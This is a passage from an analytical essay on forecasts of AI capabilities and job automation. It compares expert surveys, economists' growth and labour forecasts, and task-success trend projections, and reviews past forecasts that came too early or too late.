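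The two questions also had different introductions. Grace and colleagues told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They first asked the FAOL group about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate, such as plumbing in old houses, may well give a later date than someone asked about "tasks" in general. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents may have expected people to keep AI out of at least one job, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Nobody has tested these explanations, though it would be easy to give both groups the same introduction and see how much of the gap remained.

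Grace and colleagues also varied how people answered. Half named the year by which an event would have a given probability of happening, and half gave the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers from 2023 before any statistical processing.

| Question | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
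| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until it is 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until it is 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until it is 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People who named the year by which HLMI was 50% likely gave a median answer of 20 years away. People who estimated the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%. After processing, HLMI became 50% likely in 17 years according to the first group and in 34 years according to the second.

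The date 2116 also combines sharply divided answers. Adamczewski found that when the FAOL answers are converted into probabilities for 2080 or 2100, one large group is close to 0% and another is close to 100%. The combined date is therefore a poor guide to what a typical researcher believed. It is also sensitive to how the answers are combined. The original method puts the date by which FAOL is 80% likely at 2843.

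Adamczewski prefers to merge the two questions and report a range, with a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The researchers still disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Merging also doesn't correct for misreading, because if most researchers misread one of the questions, half of the merged estimate is wrong.

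Neither 2047 nor 2116 deserves much weight as a date, and anyone who quotes only one of them is choosing which conclusion to present. The change in forecasts over time is better evidence, because AI Impacts kept the questions nearly the same. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. The researchers came to expect faster progress, but this doesn't show that they had become better at predicting it. Grace and colleagues point out that the researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

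The forecasts for individual tasks fit the difference between desk work and physical work. The researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks, including folding laundry, at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. Wiring a house and research-level mathematics were among the tasks they expected to take longest.

### Forecasts of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because half of the 80% falls before that date.

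The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Like most definitions of AGI, this one leaves out physical jobs such as bricklaying and fruit picking. The bar is far above the typical person's ability, which helps explain why the dates are later than some others. Sarma and colleagues report central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power.

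Asking people to predict what a panel will agree on gives a vague question a definite answer, but the results are easy to misread. The institute originally reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. According to a correction in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. If every expert were certain the share would be 23%, the average answer would be 23%, yet none of them would expect most of the panel to choose it.

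The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI was already here, 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 3.9% thought it was impossible. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the field, but most of these researchers evidently doubted that today's methods could produce AGI and didn't believe in a permanent limit.

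### What economists expect if progress is rapid

A date for AGI isn't enough to predict what would happen to the economy afterwards. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked about the technology and its effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

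Each forecaster made one set of forecasts for the world as they expected it to be, and another assuming that AI would make rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

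The table gives each group's median forecast. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. Karger and colleagues grouped the company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
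| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while Binder calculates that a fully automated economy would double in 1.2 years. Even the AI experts' median forecast is far closer to ordinary growth than to Binder's figure, though some individual experts forecast growth of more than 10% a year. Economists expect labour force participation to fall if AI progresses rapidly, but ageing would lower it even without AI. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the expected fall to AI, or about 10 million jobs.

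The economists were less certain than their median forecasts suggest. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's range for growth was 1% to 7%. The economists' combined forecasts for the same scenario gave about a 14% chance that labor force participation would fall below 45% by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues compared the sources of disagreement statistically and found the opposite. Economists given the same scenario for AI's capabilities still expected very different economies. If that is right, better AI systems alone won't settle the disagreement. But the scenario leaves room for interpretation, because a robot that can "assist" in any factory might not be able to run one. Economists who agree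 on the economics could still give different forecasts if some pictured robots helping workers and others pictured robots replacing them.

Economists expected rapid AI progress to cut the share of blue-collar workers from 13% of the labour force in 2025 to 8% in 2050. White-collar work would stay at about 20%, and care and service work would grow from 46% to 57%. Kording and Marinescu's model also shows people moving out of desk work into jobs that must be done in a particular place, but those places include building sites, while the economists expected the growth to be in care and services.

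The forecasts for farmers, builders and teachers are much less informative. Karger and colleagues gave each participant ten of 43 occupational groups and asked which would grow by 2030. They report the share of economists who expected growth, not how much growth they expected. Most economists thought blue-collar groups would generally shrink, and assuming rapid progress made no statistically clear difference to the rankings. With 69 economists, each group got about 16 answers on average, enough to detect only a very large difference. Farm workers have no long-run forecast of their own because they are grouped with public-sector workers in a leftover category.

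### Extending a trend

A forecaster can also measure past progress and assume that it will continue. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this for more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations. They gave 41 language models examples of the tasks. Workers with experience of the job then rated how a manager would view each result, in over 60,000 evaluations. A result counted as a success only if the manager could use it without edits.

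The second column below covers every model in the study, including old and small ones. The third extends the trend for leading models to 2030.

| Standard | Success rate, all models | Projected for leading models by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

The projection is simple in outline. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, leading models' success at the lowest standard rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If it starts at 30% and halves every two and a half years, then after five and a quarter years it is

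30% × 0.5^(5.25/2.5) ≈ 7%

which is a 93% success rate at the end of 2030. The trend covers 15 months, so the forecast extends it for about four times as long as anyone observed it. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, because growth in computing power or better algorithms could slow.

The results from Mertens and colleagues also suggest that progress will be less sudden than METR's time horizons imply. The success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. By METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 80% to 50% over a similar range. Mertens and colleagues call the gradual pattern a *rising tide*, in which AI gets better at short and long tasks together. In a *crashing wave*, AI would go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to passing nearly all of them in a short time. Both patterns may be real, because the two groups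 used very different tasks and people's ratings are more forgiving than software that checks whether a program runs.

A 93% success rate would not be enough to automate an occupation. If a job involved 20 such tasks a week and failures were independent, AI would complete about 23% of weeks without a failure (0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23), and someone would have to find the mistakes in the other weeks.

The study covers very little of the work done on farms and building sites. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, then kept only those with a substantial amount of text, excluding purely physical work. This selection produced the odd-looking result that models did best in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and worst in legal work, at 49.8%. The 69% covers tasks such as writing up a fault and doesn't measure whether a machine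 could fix it. The same filter would exclude keeping order in a classroom, though it could include writing a lesson plan.

### Forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known failed forecast about machines and work. He wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Machines could not do this in 1985, and by late 2026 they still couldn't wire a house or run a classroom.

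Simon was wrong about capability but more careful about employment. He expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving machinery, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. Construction and teaching, respectively, are still good examples.

In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment*, which estimated the probability that each of 702 American occupations could be automated. Its most quoted result was that about 47% of American jobs were at high risk, meaning a probability above 70% (Broady, Dunson and Barr, *Rethinking Automation Risk*, 2026). The figures for the three test industries vary widely.

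| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Construction labourers | 88% |
| Crop workers | 87% |
| Bricklayers | 82% |
| Carpenters | 72% |
| Electricians | 15% |
| Farmers and farm managers | 5% |
| Secondary school teachers | 0.8% |
| Elementary school teachers | 0.4% |

These numbers look more precise than they are. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a model to extend the labels to the rest, using official descriptions of the skills each job needs. Bricklayers got 82% because bricklaying resembled jobs that those researchers thought a machine could do, but nobody had observed how often such jobs were automated.

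Broady and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bankers Association, compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with American employment and wages between 2019 and 2024. Employment did worse in high- and moderate-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, so the ranking had some value. But wages rose in all three groups. Broady and colleagues also used a newer measure of how well jobs suit AI, based on what people do with Microsoft's Copilot. Writing, programming and sales score high on it, though Frey and Osborne had considered many of those jobs fairly safe. The highest-scoring occupations gained jobs and pay overall.

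This doesn't refute the 47% figure. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could technically do, perhaps within a decade or two, and did not predict how many employers would automate. Their period runs until about 2033, and the years from 2019 to 2024 include the pandemic, which hit low-paid service jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. The main mistake was to read "47% of jobs at high risk" as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear.

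Radiology is a clearer example of a mistaken forecast about jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better than them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals still had a shortage of radiologists in 2025.

### Forecasts that came too late

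Recent forecasts of AI test scores, by contrast, have been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's results on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. They expected the best system to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored 50%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

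The AI researchers who answered Grace and colleagues in 2023 may have made the same mistake. They expected that AI could prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal in 22 years, and solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in 27, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Three years later, AI had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. If even one is good enough for such a journal, AI gained that ability about 19 years earlier than the researchers' central estimate.

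However, a median forecast date still leaves some chance that the event will happen much earlier. If something has the same chance of happening every year and is 50% likely within 22 years, it has a 9% chance of happening within three (1 − 0.5^(3/22) ≈ 0.09). One arrival that early is mildly surprising, but several in a row are much harder to explain by chance. Results in mathematics are closely related, though, so they shouldn't count as fully independent.

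Experts may still be underestimating AI progress. In April 2026, the best system had an 80% time horizon of about 1.5 hours on METR's tasks. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the time horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030. Superforecasters predicted 2028, and the public 2037. The experts' two forecasts are consistent only if they expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or thought that METR's test would stop giving usable results.

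### How strong the pattern is

These cases suggest that forecasters tend to expect AI to change employment sooner than it does and to pass tests later than it does. A plausible reason is that developers can train AI directly on problems with checkable answers, while replacing a worker requires AI to do all the untidy parts of the job, often with a machine that hasn't been built yet. Employers also take time to adopt AI.

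There is fairly good evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI test scores, at least since 2021. Different groups made numerical forecasts in advance, and the results exceeded them by a wide margin. Some earlier forecasts expected progress too soon. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. AI researchers estimated dates for 18 milestones in 2016, and had moved 15 of those dates later by the time of the subsequent surveys that Grace and colleagues report.

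The evidence about employment is weaker. It rests on a few famous cases, and people remember a failed prophecy of mass unemployment better than a modest forecast that came true. Simon was wrong about what machines could do, and the period covered by Frey and Osborne's forecast isn't over. Hinton's forecast is the best example, but it concerns one profession. Economists have also underestimated what computers could do, as when they thought computers wouldn't be able to make medical diagnoses.

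Most of the forecasts that predicted AI would pass tests later than it did were made after 2020, when AI was improving unusually fast. The well-known forecasts that predicted AI would replace workers too soon are older. If AI now begins to replace workers as quickly as it has passed tests, forecasts based on the older record will give dates that are too late.

Better evidence should be available in 2030, when several forecasts can be checked. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of American working hours by then, up from about 3.4% in 2024, and with 24.2% if progress was rapid. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said 18%, according to Portfolio. None of these figures measures replacement, because a person is still working during each assisted hour. To forecast replacement on farms, on building sites and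 in schools, forecasters would need to predict the hours of human labour per tonne of fruit, per house and per pupil, which few have tried to do.
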